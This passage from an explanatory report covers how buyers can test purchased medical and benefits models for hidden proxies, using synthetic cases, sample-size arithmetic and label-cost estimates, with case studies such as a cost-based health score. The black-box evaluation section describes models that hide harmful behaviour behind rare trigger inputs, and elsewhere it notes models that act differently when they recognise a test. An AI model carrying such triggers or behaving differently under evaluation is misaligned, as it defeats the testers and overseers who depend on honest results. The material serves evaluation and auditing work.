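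For images, a buyer could follow Badgeley and colleagues and check whether a model can predict each variable in the buyer's records from the image, and whether that variable is associated with the diagnosis. A variable that meets both conditions could serve as a proxy. In their data, these checks hardly shortened the list, because a model could predict all 19 of the patient and hospital variables they tested. Fifteen of those were associated with fractures overall, and the other four were associated with fractures on at least one scanner.

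Reading the proxies off the model would be easier. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes an agent whose rules form a small decision tree. The tree shows that the agent has learned to follow the wall and avoid lava but has no rule for finding the goal. The buyer of a closed model has no such tree but can fit one to imitate the model's outputs. The thesis found that trees made by imitation often perform much worse than the original, so a buyer should use one only to suggest conflict cases and then run those cases on the model itself.

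Language models can add to the list with little effort. The hospital could give a model a description of every field in its records, ask how each field might come to reflect staff concern, and have it draft conflict cases for the most plausible answers. Doctors would have to check the drafts, and the audit by Kelly and colleagues suggests that doctors might reject a large share of them.

A buyer can roughly estimate how many possible proxies are still missing with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the nurses list 12 possible proxies and the data analysts, working separately, list 10. If 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15, and the two groups have already named 14. If only 3 appear on both lists, the estimate is 40, and they have named 19. The method assumes that the groups think independently and that all proxies are equally easy to think of. Neither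 assumption is likely to be true, and both groups would probably overlook a proxy left over from an earlier stage of training, so the real number may well be higher.

A representative test already counts the errors that unlisted proxies cause now. The remaining danger is that a later change will weaken the link between one of those proxies and illness. The hospital often knows about such changes in advance because it plans them. If it intends to change its rules for ordering cultures, for example, the testers can ask which entries in the record will change in meaning and build conflict cases for those first.

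## Synthetic test cases and how faithful they need to be

A hospital's old records may contain only a handful of patients whose illness staff missed. To get more such records, testers can use a generator, a program that learns from real records and produces new ones. They can use it to produce exactly the kind of case they lack, at little cost. But the new records have to resemble real ones in the right respects, and people use "fidelity" for at least three kinds of resemblance.

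### Cases, sets and scores

A record has case realism if it could belong to a real patient. The simplest measure is the share of cases that knowledgeable people accept as valid. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) used this measure for generated pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, animals and vehicles. Reviewers accepted 44% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the subject and the generator's settings. The hospital could mix 100 synthetic records with 100 real ones, ask a panel of doctors to judge whether each is valid without telling them which are which, and compare the acceptance rates.

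Set fidelity concerns proportions and correlations. Every record in a set may be plausible even though the set has too many young patients, or shows no link between fever and a fast pulse. A standard measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

Here the x's are n real cases, the y's are n synthetic cases, and k is a similarity score, close to 1 for two nearly identical cases and close to 0 for two very different ones. The formula adds together the average similarity within each of the two sets, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The result is 0 when the two sets are identical.

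Score fidelity depends on the model under test as well as the data. It is high if the model gets about the same score on the synthetic set as on real cases, so the measure is the gap between the two:

$$\Delta=\left|A(f;\text{real})-A(f;\text{synthetic})\right|$$

where f is the model and A is the chosen score, such as the AUROC.

A generator can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Merabishvili and colleagues tried a setting that pulls every generated picture towards the average picture. For the digits, a moderate setting raised the number that reviewers accepted from 11 to 20 out of 25, but made the pictures about a fifth less varied. A similar setting for patient records would probably produce more believable patients and fewer unusual ones.

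Good set fidelity does not guarantee good score fidelity either. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) compared three generators on the same data. Two had similar MMDs of 0.0014 and 0.0034, while the third had 0.46. For the largest group of people in the data, estimates of a model's accuracy were off by about 0.3 percentage points on average with test sets from the best generator, and by 16 points with those from the second-best.

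### Copying the data or breaking the link

Suppose the hospital trains a generator on the 2,000 admissions in test B, 2% of which were conflict cases. A generator with perfect set fidelity would reproduce the proportions in test B. The testers could also have it generate equal numbers of all four kinds of patient.

| | Faithful set: staff worried | Faithful set: staff not worried | Rebalanced set: staff worried | Rebalanced set: staff not worried |
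|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ill | 180 | 20 | 500 | 500 |
| Well | 20 | 1,780 | 500 | 500 |

The worry model's accuracy falls from 98% on the faithful set to 50% on the rebalanced set, where its AUROC is no better than guessing. The illness model is right for every patient in both sets. The faithful set estimates how often a model will be wrong on our ward as it is today, and the rebalanced set tests whether it follows illness or staff worry when the two disagree.

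To rebalance the set, the testers have to depart from the data on purpose, because a faithful generator produces conflict cases at the same rate however many patients it makes. If it made 200,000 patients instead of 2,000, conflict cases would still make up 2% of them. If the hospital had trained the generator on test A, which contains no conflict cases because staff notice every ill patient in it, a perfectly faithful generator would never produce one.

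MMD penalizes this departure. If k is 1 for two patients in the same cell of the table and 0 for any other pair, the formula gives 0 for the faithful set and 0.55 for the rebalanced one. A buyer that picked the test set with the lowest MMD would discard the one that can expose the worry model. Calculating MMD within each cell makes more sense, because it compares synthetic unnoticed patients only with real unnoticed patients.

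Van Breugel and colleagues give a recipe for departing from the data in one respect only. They change how common certain features are and leave the rest of the record as it was, given those features. Applied to the four cells, this is

$$p_{\text{new}}(c,r)=q(c)\,p(r\mid c)$$

where c is the patient's cell, r is the rest of the record, p describes the real data, and q is the set of proportions that the testers choose.

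If the recipe works, the hospital can answer both questions from the rebalanced set. Suppose a model has the error rates from the earlier matched test: 12% for noticed ill patients, 58% for unnoticed ill patients, 41% for well patients with orders, and 9% for well patients without orders. Its average error on the rebalanced set is 30%. Weighting the same rates by the real proportions gives 0.09 × 12% + 0.01 × 58% + 0.01 × 41% + 0.89 × 9%, or about 10%, the error rate the hospital should expect on the ward.

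The test then works only if the 500 synthetic unnoticed patients resemble real ones. The generator has only 20 real examples to learn from in test B and none in test A, so it will also draw on the other ill patients, who were probably more obviously ill. A model that relies on orders but also reacts to a pulse of 150 could then pass the test and still miss the real unnoticed patients, whose pulse is 105.

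Synthetic records can also reveal staff worry indirectly. If the generator leaves out the orders for a supposedly unnoticed patient but still has a nurse taking observations every half hour, a model that follows the frequency of observations will give that patient a high score. The intensive-care records in Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, mark whether each hourly measurement is missing, and the prediction models use this information. A generator that copies those gaps faithfully may also copy signs of what staff thought worth measuring. To check for this, the testers can remove the orders and train a simple program to guess, from the remaining entries about staff behaviour, which of the synthetic ill patients are supposed to be unnoticed. If it guesses well, the generator has not fully separated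 illness from worry.

Simulators allow tighter control because their designers set each element directly. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests, pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same location and with identical traffic, so that only one thing differs. It is meant to test whether a driving system relies on sound concepts or on unreliable patterns, which is close to what the hospital wants to know about its urgency score. The paper does not argue that the results carry over directly to real roads.

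### Experiments with records and scans

Most experiments on synthetic test data have tried to measure a model's accuracy for small groups of people. Testing whether a model pursues the intended goal or a proxy is a different task, but the main difficulty is also a shortage of real cases.

Van Breugel and colleagues trained a generator on a model's test set and used it to produce as many synthetic cases for each small group as the test set had for its largest group. They compared the model's accuracy on these cases with its accuracy on a much larger set of real cases that was not used to train the generator. For groups defined by two features at once, such as young women, accuracy estimates from the synthetic cases were off by 11.9 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for estimates from the original test set. The method needs only the model's outputs and the tester's own cases,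 so the buyer of a closed model could use it.

A generator can improve on the data it learned from by applying patterns from the whole data set to small groups, which reduces the effect of chance. This works if the small group follows the same patterns as the rest of the data, but conflict cases by definition do not.

Some errors were also much larger than the average. In one comparison, the model's accuracy as estimated with the best generator was off by nearly 18 percentage points for a group that made up 9% of the data. Van Breugel and colleagues found that their uncertainty intervals became too wide to be useful for groups with fewer than ten real cases, and they advise testers to collect more data in that situation.

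They also tested whether synthetic data could predict how models trained on American patients would rank in Britain. They trained several models on American prostate cancer records to predict which patients would die. They then gave the generator the British distribution of a few features, such as age, and let it fill in the rest from what it had learned about American patients. The models ranked in the same order on the synthetic patients as on real British records. The average error in their estimated performance was 0.023 with the synthetic data, compared with 0.258 with the American test set. The estimates were worse when the generator had the British figures for only one feature, because British patients differed in other ways too.

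Ibrahim and colleagues applied the idea to the first 24 hours of intensive-care stays, using two databases with about 151,000 patients in total. With their best generator, a model's AUROC on synthetic patients differed from its AUROC on real patients by less than 0.014. They also divided the patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity, kept 80% of each group as a reference, and treated the other 20% as the small test set that a hospital might have. In 72% to 84% of the groups, a large synthetic sample came closer to the reference than the small real test set did.

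A later paper by Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, ranked seven groups of patients by how well a model detected COVID-19 in their chest scans. The ranking from synthetic scans exactly matched the ranking from a large set of real scans, while a small real set's ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.61 with that of the large set. For groups with fewer than 1,500 real images, the synthetic scans gave estimates closer to the large set's than the small real set did. For larger groups, the small real set's estimates were closer.

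Both comparisons probably overstate the quality of the synthetic sets, because the generators were trained on much of the reference data. At least 64% of the reference images in the scan experiment, and all of the reference data in the intensive-care experiment, came from the generator's training data. A hospital that has only the small set could not train such a generator, so the results of van Breugel and colleagues are a better guide to what a buyer can achieve.

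The scan experiment also leaves open whether synthetic patients can be used to rank different classifiers, as a hospital choosing between vendors would want to do. Even a correct overall score would not show that the scores for individual groups are correct. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that a synthetic sample can match a population's average and still be wrong for every group within it, if the errors cancel out.

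### Tests written by language models

The benefits office could have a language model write its test letters. Evidence is mixed on whether such tests rank models correctly. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had language models write questions from the documents behind twelve existing sets of human-written questions, then gave both kinds of question to language models of different sizes. The model rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between accuracy scores was lower, at 0.74.

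Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, found a less encouraging result for buyers. They tested systems that search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model, which writes the answer. The rankings from synthetic and human questions mostly agreed when only the search settings differed, but often disagreed, and were sometimes reversed, when the language model differed. Many buyers need to choose between language models, so this limits how far they can rely on synthetic questions. However, the study compared only five language models, so a small change in scores could alter the order.

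The synthetic questions were also more specific than the often vague questions of real users, and the systems did better on them. *SHELF* (2026) cites a similar finding by Gill and colleagues, whose model-written versions of two reading tests met the guidelines for valid questions but were easier for models than the human-written originals. Synthetic letters may also be too easy. If the office asks the language model for a rambling letter that mentions an eviction, the model may make the eviction easy to find. A product that follows tone but notices hardship when it is stated plainly would then pass.

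### Simulated and physical driving failures

Driving research offers direct evidence on whether failures in artificial tests also happen in reality, because engineers can repeat a simulated run with a physical vehicle. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) surveyed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They explain that a simulator can give false confidence by missing failures that occur on the road, or false alarms by producing failures that don't. They conclude that making a simulation more realistic does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests give the same verdict.

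For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a detailed virtual copy of a Californian test track. In their scenario, a full-sized car turned right while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and went on. They ran many variations in the simulator and repeated a selection on the track with a dummy pedestrian. Of the repeated cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. More than a third of the simulated failures repeated on the track were thus false alarms, although there were few track runs.

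Simulated passes were much less reliable in an experiment with a small robotic car. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran the same courses physically, in simulation and in mixed reality, where the physical car drives but a computer adds virtual objects to its sensor data. They tested one driving system that used a camera and another that detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with light.

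| System and course | Physical failures | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lidar system, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator gave false confidence in two of these cases and false alarms in the other. To find out why the lidar system's simulated and physical results differed, the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed every run, both physically and in simulation. The system had been failing to perceive the obstacles properly, and the simulator's clean sensor data had hidden this.

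Mixed-reality tests matched the failure rate of physical tests in all three cases. The hospital's closest equivalent to a mixed-reality test is a real record with the orders deleted. The experiment used a very small car and few runs, but it gives the hospital some reason to prefer edited records to wholly synthetic ones.

How much realism a test needs also depends on what it tests. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulation good enough for testing how a car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing what it perceives. Similarly, synthetic records with smooth hourly readings might be good enough for testing whether a model relies on orders, but they would be of little use for testing how it handles a loose sensor.

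*Mind the Gap!* (2021) suggests that engineers with a limited budget for physical tests first repeat the simulated runs that the system passed with the least certainty. The hospital usually sees only scores, so it could start with synthetic patients who scored just above the cut-off of 60 and look for real patients like them.

### What can go wrong, and how to check

A generator may leave out rare kinds of patient even if the testers ask for the right cell. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that generators can match overall summaries while distorting small groups, and that nothing in their design guarantees that they cover rare cases. The hospital can check by hiding some real unnoticed patients from the generator. If it hides ten and four have no close counterpart among the synthetic patients, the generator is probably missing a kind of patient that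 matters. "Close" could mean no further apart than real patients in the same cell usually are.

Labels can be wrong because a generator does not always produce what the testers ask for. In the scan experiment, a separate program recognised the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of the synthetic scans, when guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The program may have been bad at judging age, but a tester could not assume that the ages were right. If a fifth of the synthetic patients labelled "ill" are actually well, a perfect model will appear to miss 20% of the ill patients. Doctors should therefore label a random sample without seeing what the testers requested. For written questions, Majurski and Matuszek had a language model check each answer against the source document. This is quicker, but the checker may make the same mistakes as the generator.

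Synthetic cases may also have features that distinguish them from real ones. Suppose the testers use real records for ordinary patients and synthetic ones for conflict cases, and the synthetic records never have a missing reading. A model that reacts to complete records will then score the two groups differently for a reason that has nothing to do with orders. Synthetic text may also differ in style. *SHELF* cites evidence that search programs rank model-written text well above equivalent human text, so a product might move a synthetic letter up the queue because of how it is written.

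The best protection is to produce all four kinds of patient in the same way, so that any sign that a record is synthetic appears in every cell. Testers can look for such signs by training a program to tell real records from synthetic ones and trying it on records it has not seen. An AUROC near 0.5 means the program cannot tell them apart. If it can, the testers should find and fix the entries that distinguish the synthetic records, especially since some models may behave differently when they recognise an artificial test.

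A blind spot that the generator shares with the model under test is the hardest fault to notice. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three language models write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate their own and one another's texts into English, and grade the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first on its own test. When an independent program graded the translations, the models' advantage on their own texts shrank but did not disappear. Each model tended to write in its own repetitive style, which it could translate more easily. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias but did not remove it.

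A second set of test cases, generated by another developer's model, is a useful check. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked language models on two sets of synthetic conversations, each generated by a different model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.917, which rose to 0.979 when the two generating models were excluded, so the choice of generator mainly affected those models' own positions. A buyer should at least avoid generating a product's test with the model that underlies the product.

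Two generators can still make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. A generator trained on the same old hospital records as the urgency score may also have learned that ill patients have orders. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) shows a related problem. Testing a model on data from the same generator that supplied its training data gives a biased estimate of its errors. The buyer should therefore ask whether the vendor used synthetic records in training, and where those records came from.

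The hospital should keep some real conflict cases for a final comparison, whatever generator it uses. If the model misses 11 of 20 real unnoticed patients and 55% of the synthetic ones, the synthetic patients seem about as difficult as the real ones. If it misses only 5% of the synthetic ones, the hospital should trust the result from the real patients.

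## How many test cases are needed

A hospital that sets aside 20 real unnoticed patients for its final test may learn little if the model gets them all right. A model that misses one such patient in twenty on average would still get all 20 right about 36% of the time (0.95^20). The number of cases needed depends on how the hospital finds them and how large a fault it wants to detect.

### Random cases and the rule of three

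Suppose a share ε of admissions are conflict cases and the hospital draws m admissions at random. Each draw has a 1 − ε chance of missing a conflict case, so the chance that all m draws miss is (1 − ε)^m. If one admission in 1,000 is a conflict case, a test of 1,000 admissions has a 37% chance of containing none.

To keep that chance below some small number η, the hospital needs (1 − ε)^m ≤ η. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), it is enough that e^(−mε) ≤ η. Taking logarithms gives

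$$m\ge\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one conflict case, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the hospital needs about 3/ε admissions, or 3,000 in this example.

By the same arithmetic, a model that makes no errors on n random cases could still have a true error rate above zero, but a rate much above 3/n would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can claim, with 95% confidence, a complication rate below about 3%.

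The rate in this table can be the share of conflict cases among admissions or the share of cases on which a model errs:

| True rate | Random cases for a 95% chance of at least one | Chance that 1,000 random cases contain none |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | almost 0% |
| 1% | 299 | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of test questions for language models, most of which check for harmful answers. Seven of the eight had at least 299 questions, enough to test for a fault that appears once in a hundred. The largest had 2,100, too few to test for one that appears once in a thousand.

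### Why chosen cases need smaller numbers

The hospital needs far fewer cases if it deliberately tests conflict cases instead of waiting for them to occur among random admissions. If a model wrongly follows staff orders in 5% of conflict cases, 59 conflict cases give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If one in 1,000 random admissions is a conflict case, the fault would appear on average once in 20,000 admissions, and the hospital would need about 60,000 admissions for the same chance.

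A model that follows the proxy nearly all the time is even easier to expose. Suppose a worry-following model would get 90% of conflict cases wrong and an illness-following model 10%. The illness-following model is then nine times as likely to answer each case correctly. If the hospital starts with a 20% suspicion that the model follows worry, one correct answer lowers this to 2.7%, and a second, on an unrelated patient, lowers it to 0.3%. Kaur makes the same point with invented rates. Suppose a procedure exposes 90% of bad models and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, while a bad model fails a fixed question once in 1,000 and a good one once in 2,000. One clean run of the procedure is then about as strong evidence that a model is good as 4,400 fixed questions all answered correctly.

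Real models are more likely to rely on both illness and orders, as the skin-lesion classifiers seemed to rely on both lesions and ink. The hospital should therefore use enough test cases to detect the weakest reliance on orders that it would refuse to accept.

### Comparing two error rates

One error on a conflict case proves little, since the model may have made an ordinary mistake or the label may be wrong. If doctors mislabel 2% of cases, a perfect model has a 70% chance of at least one apparent error in 59 cases. A real error may also be too rare to matter. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that a single failure shows only that failure is possible, not whether the failure rate is acceptable. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults each caused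 a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

The hospital can instead compare the error rate on conflict cases with the rate on matched ordinary cases. Suppose the true rates are 25% and 5%. The hospital wants no more than a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. A standard formula for the number of cases in each group is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

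where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk (in a test that looks for a difference in either direction) and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 0.25 and 0.05, n is 49. With only 20 patients in each group, the hospital would detect the difference about 40% of the time.

The number of cases needed rises quickly as the difference between the two rates shrinks. To tell 10% from 5%, the hospital needs about 435 cases in each group. At very low rates, comparing two groups takes many more cases than showing that one rate is below a limit. Kaur calculates that telling 1% from 0.5% takes 4,670 cases in each group, whereas 299 clean cases are enough to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

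Testing more proxies also requires more cases per group, because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5% across ten comparisons, the hospital has to lower the risk for each one to 0.5%, which raises the number of cases needed in each group from 49 to 84.

Edited copies can reduce the number of patients needed, because each patient serves as their own comparison, but the sham edits are still necessary. If deleting the orders had no consistent effect, changes from "caught" to "missed" would be about as common as changes the other way. The chance of ten changes all going from "caught" to "missed" would then be 1 in 1,024.

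### Cases that count for less than one

All these numbers assume independent cases. Four versions of one patient are not independent, because a model that fails one version is more likely to fail the others. The usual correction divides the number of cases by

$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

where k is the number of versions per patient and ρ measures how strongly their results go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If ρ is 0.5, four versions of each patient give a divisor of 2.5, so 49 cases are worth only about 20. Kaur describes this as an approximation. To match 49 separate patients, the testers would need about 123 cases made from 31 patients. That may be a good bargain for a hospital that has plenty of computing time but few unnoticed patients.

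When an expert adjusts each input in response to the last answer, none of the attempts is independent of the others, so Kaur counts a hundred of them as a single trial. Such a search may be an excellent way to find a fault, but if it finds nothing, the testers cannot count it as 100 clean cases when they apply the rule of three.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times through a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with different random numbers and settings, and recorded whether the model usually refused. A single run disagreed with the majority for about 7.5% of prompts. With three runs, the disagreement fell to about 5%. The benefits office should therefore run each letter several times, but repeats only measure the model's result on that letter more accurately, so the office still needs to test new letters.

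### A mathematical limit on black-box testing

The hospital may also test the model under one set of conditions and use it under another. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out how badly this can mislead a tester. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical outputs except on a set of "trigger" inputs. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test inputs but at least a share δ of the inputs in use. L is the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and others, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the hospital, the triggers are conflict cases, which might be rare in the vendor's test records and common on a badly staffed ward.

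The tester draws m random test inputs, sees the outputs and estimates the average harm in use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the expected error of the estimate for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The last factor is the familiar probability of meeting no trigger. When that happens, both models have produced the same outputs, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both, although their true harm differs by at least δL. Even an estimate halfway between would be wrong by half that gap. (The formula has a quarter instead of a half because the proof takes a shortcut.)

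If L = 1, the unsafe model always does harm on a trigger and never otherwise, so with δ = 20% it does harm in 20% of cases in use. With ε = 0.1%, the bound on the expected error is then 4.5 percentage points after 100 random tests, 1.8 after 1,000 and 0.25 after 3,000.

An adaptive tester can choose any input, including ones unlike the test records, and learn from each answer. For this tester, Srivastava scatters the triggers over the inputs by a random rule, so that no answer gives a clue to where they are. Each new query then has the same chance ε of hitting one, and the bound is

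$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

This bound is much weaker. With the same figures, it shows only that the expected error is at least 0.02 percentage points after 100 queries, and it gives no information after 1,000. It contains ε in place of δ because triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in the test. Srivastava also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could hide a behaviour that appears constantly in use but that no tester with realistic computing power would find from inputs and outputs.

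These are worst cases, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. Randomly scattered triggers also resemble a planted behaviour more than a proxy, and people who know the ward have a fair chance of guessing a proxy.

The bounds also assume that the tester has no samples from real use, but many buyers have them. If conflict cases make up 20% of admissions on the hospital's own ward, a random sample of 14 admissions has a 95% chance of including at least one. The assumption is more realistic for a buyer whose service is new or whose ward is about to change.

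### When testing cannot reach the required rate

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced the problem of very rare failures decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Seeing one failure would take about 1.1 million years if testers ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

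Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a long run without failure entitles an observer to expect. If the observer began with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of a further t hours without failure after t₀ such hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Someone who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure must first see a billion clean hours, or have strong reasons for confidence before testing starts. A simple design or a long record with similar products might provide such reasons, but the buyer of a new closed model usually has few.

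Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process test inputs quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. Many purchased models can process old records far faster than new patients arrive, so computing time need not be the obstacle, but somebody still has to know the right answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that inexpensive simulation has made very long tests feasible, so the doubt is now whether the scoring can be trusted. They also reject a claim that other writers had attributed to them, that testing has the same numerical limit for all systems.

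These results matter when a single failure could kill people or do irreversible damage before anyone could step in, as with a model that controls a vehicle or sets the dose of a drug pump. Buyers of such models cannot rely on a test that finds no failures, and should look for a design that limits what the model can do, such as a pump with a fixed maximum dose. The results matter much less for the urgency score. Doctors and nurses still examine the patients, so the score is useful if it finds 80% of those they would have overlooked, and a buyer can check that with a few hundred cases.

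### What expert labels cost

For a small buyer, the main expense is the experts' time. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote marking schemes for an AI product that drafts medical notes. They took a median of 18 minutes per case, so each scheme cost about $29.50 at $100 an hour. In radiology, *FLARE* (2026) allows 22 minutes and 16.28 Canadian dollars to label a case, but it assumes that a radiologist costs less per hour than a data scientist. Simpler judgments are much cheaper. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal advice models, two lawyers checked whether 800 short consultations left out important facts. Each worked 15 hours at $15 an hour, so together they cost about 56 cents per consultation.

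Suppose two doctors, each paid $100 an hour, both spend 20 minutes on every chart. Comparing 49 conflict cases with 49 matched cases takes about 65 hours of their time and costs about $6,500, not including an analyst to find the patients or a third doctor to settle disagreements. Labelling 299 cases costs about $20,000, and labelling 2,995 costs about $200,000. A small hospital could probably afford to test for strong reliance on one or two proxies, but not to show that a fault occurs less than once in 1,000 cases.

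A language model wrote marking schemes for the medical notes at about two cents each. In the later rounds, its rankings of the notes agreed with the clinicians' rankings at least as well as the clinicians' agreed with one another. Part of that convergence arose because nearly all the notes had become good, which left fewer differences to judge. The ordinary patients and the conflict cases need to be labelled in the same way. If a hospital used a language model to label the ordinary patients and saved its doctors for the conflict cases, a difference in error rates could come from the labellers.

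Labelling also takes time. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, tested a purchased Epic model that predicts death within a year, alongside one built at Stanford. Waiting to see who died would have taken too long, so the researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year or two. They calculated that they needed 176 labels in primary care, 66 in general hospital medicine and 19 in the cancer ward, where they expected the most positive answers. They chose these sample sizes to check whether the models predicted roughly the right total of high-risk patients, which takes far fewer labels than finding errors in a small group. The audit still took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months.

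The hospital does not have to repeat this work each time the vendor replaces the model. The labels describe the patients, so a hospital that has kept its cases secret from the vendor can reuse them to test the new version, at little more than the cost of running it.

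## Deployed models that followed a proxy and how they were found out

Labels that can be reused for later versions of a model are valuable only if they record what the hospital cares about. The third premise of the acceptance argument is that the scoring measures the intended goal. This premise was false in three well-documented cases involving widely used models, because an obvious way of scoring each model also gave credit for following the proxy.

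### A health score that predicted spending

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs and use commercial software to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program, which gave each patient a risk score. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the program automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile, while doctors helped decide on those from the 55th to the 96th.

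The health systems wanted to find the patients in greatest need, but the program predicted what each patient's care would cost. Sicker patients usually cost more, but people who are ill and get little treatment have low costs. Because of unequal access to care, health systems spent less on Black patients than on White patients, by an average of $1,801 a year according to Healthcare Dive.

Suppose two women both have diabetes, kidney disease and heart failure. One sees three specialists, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic and misses appointments, so hers costs $7,000. A perfect predictor of cost would give the second woman a lower score, and a test that compared the predictions with the bills would count both scores as correct.

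Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and health records of nearly 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital. They compared Black and White patients who had the same score and counted their chronic illnesses. If S is the score, C the cost and H the number of chronic illnesses, the pattern they found was roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[C\mid S,\text{Black}]\approx\mathbb{E}[C\mid S,\text{White}]\qquad\text{but}\qquad\mathbb{E}[H\mid S,\text{Black}]>\mathbb{E}[H\mid S,\text{White}]$$

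Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker. Among patients the program rated as very high risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of extra-help recipients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

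A vendor that tested the model against costs could honestly have reported good accuracy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check. It might even have passed a check against illness if the testers had pooled all the patients, because patients with higher costs are more often ill. Comparing Black and White patients revealed the problem because their access to care differed, so the two groups had different costs at the same level of illness.

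A buyer could have run this test with the scores and its own records. In a group of 50,000 patients, about 1,500 are at or above the 97th percentile, which is plenty for this comparison. Counts of recorded illnesses are imperfect because they leave out illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. If the Black patients also had more undiagnosed illness, the real gap was larger than 26.3%.

This was misspecification, since the training signal rewarded predicting cost. The researchers could identify the cause of the disparity because they knew what the program predicted. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that people who lack an algorithm's training data and objective can only guess at why such a disparity arises.

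### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its first sepsis model. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), nobody had independently checked that figure before researchers at the University of Michigan, whose health system had a licence for the model, decided to.

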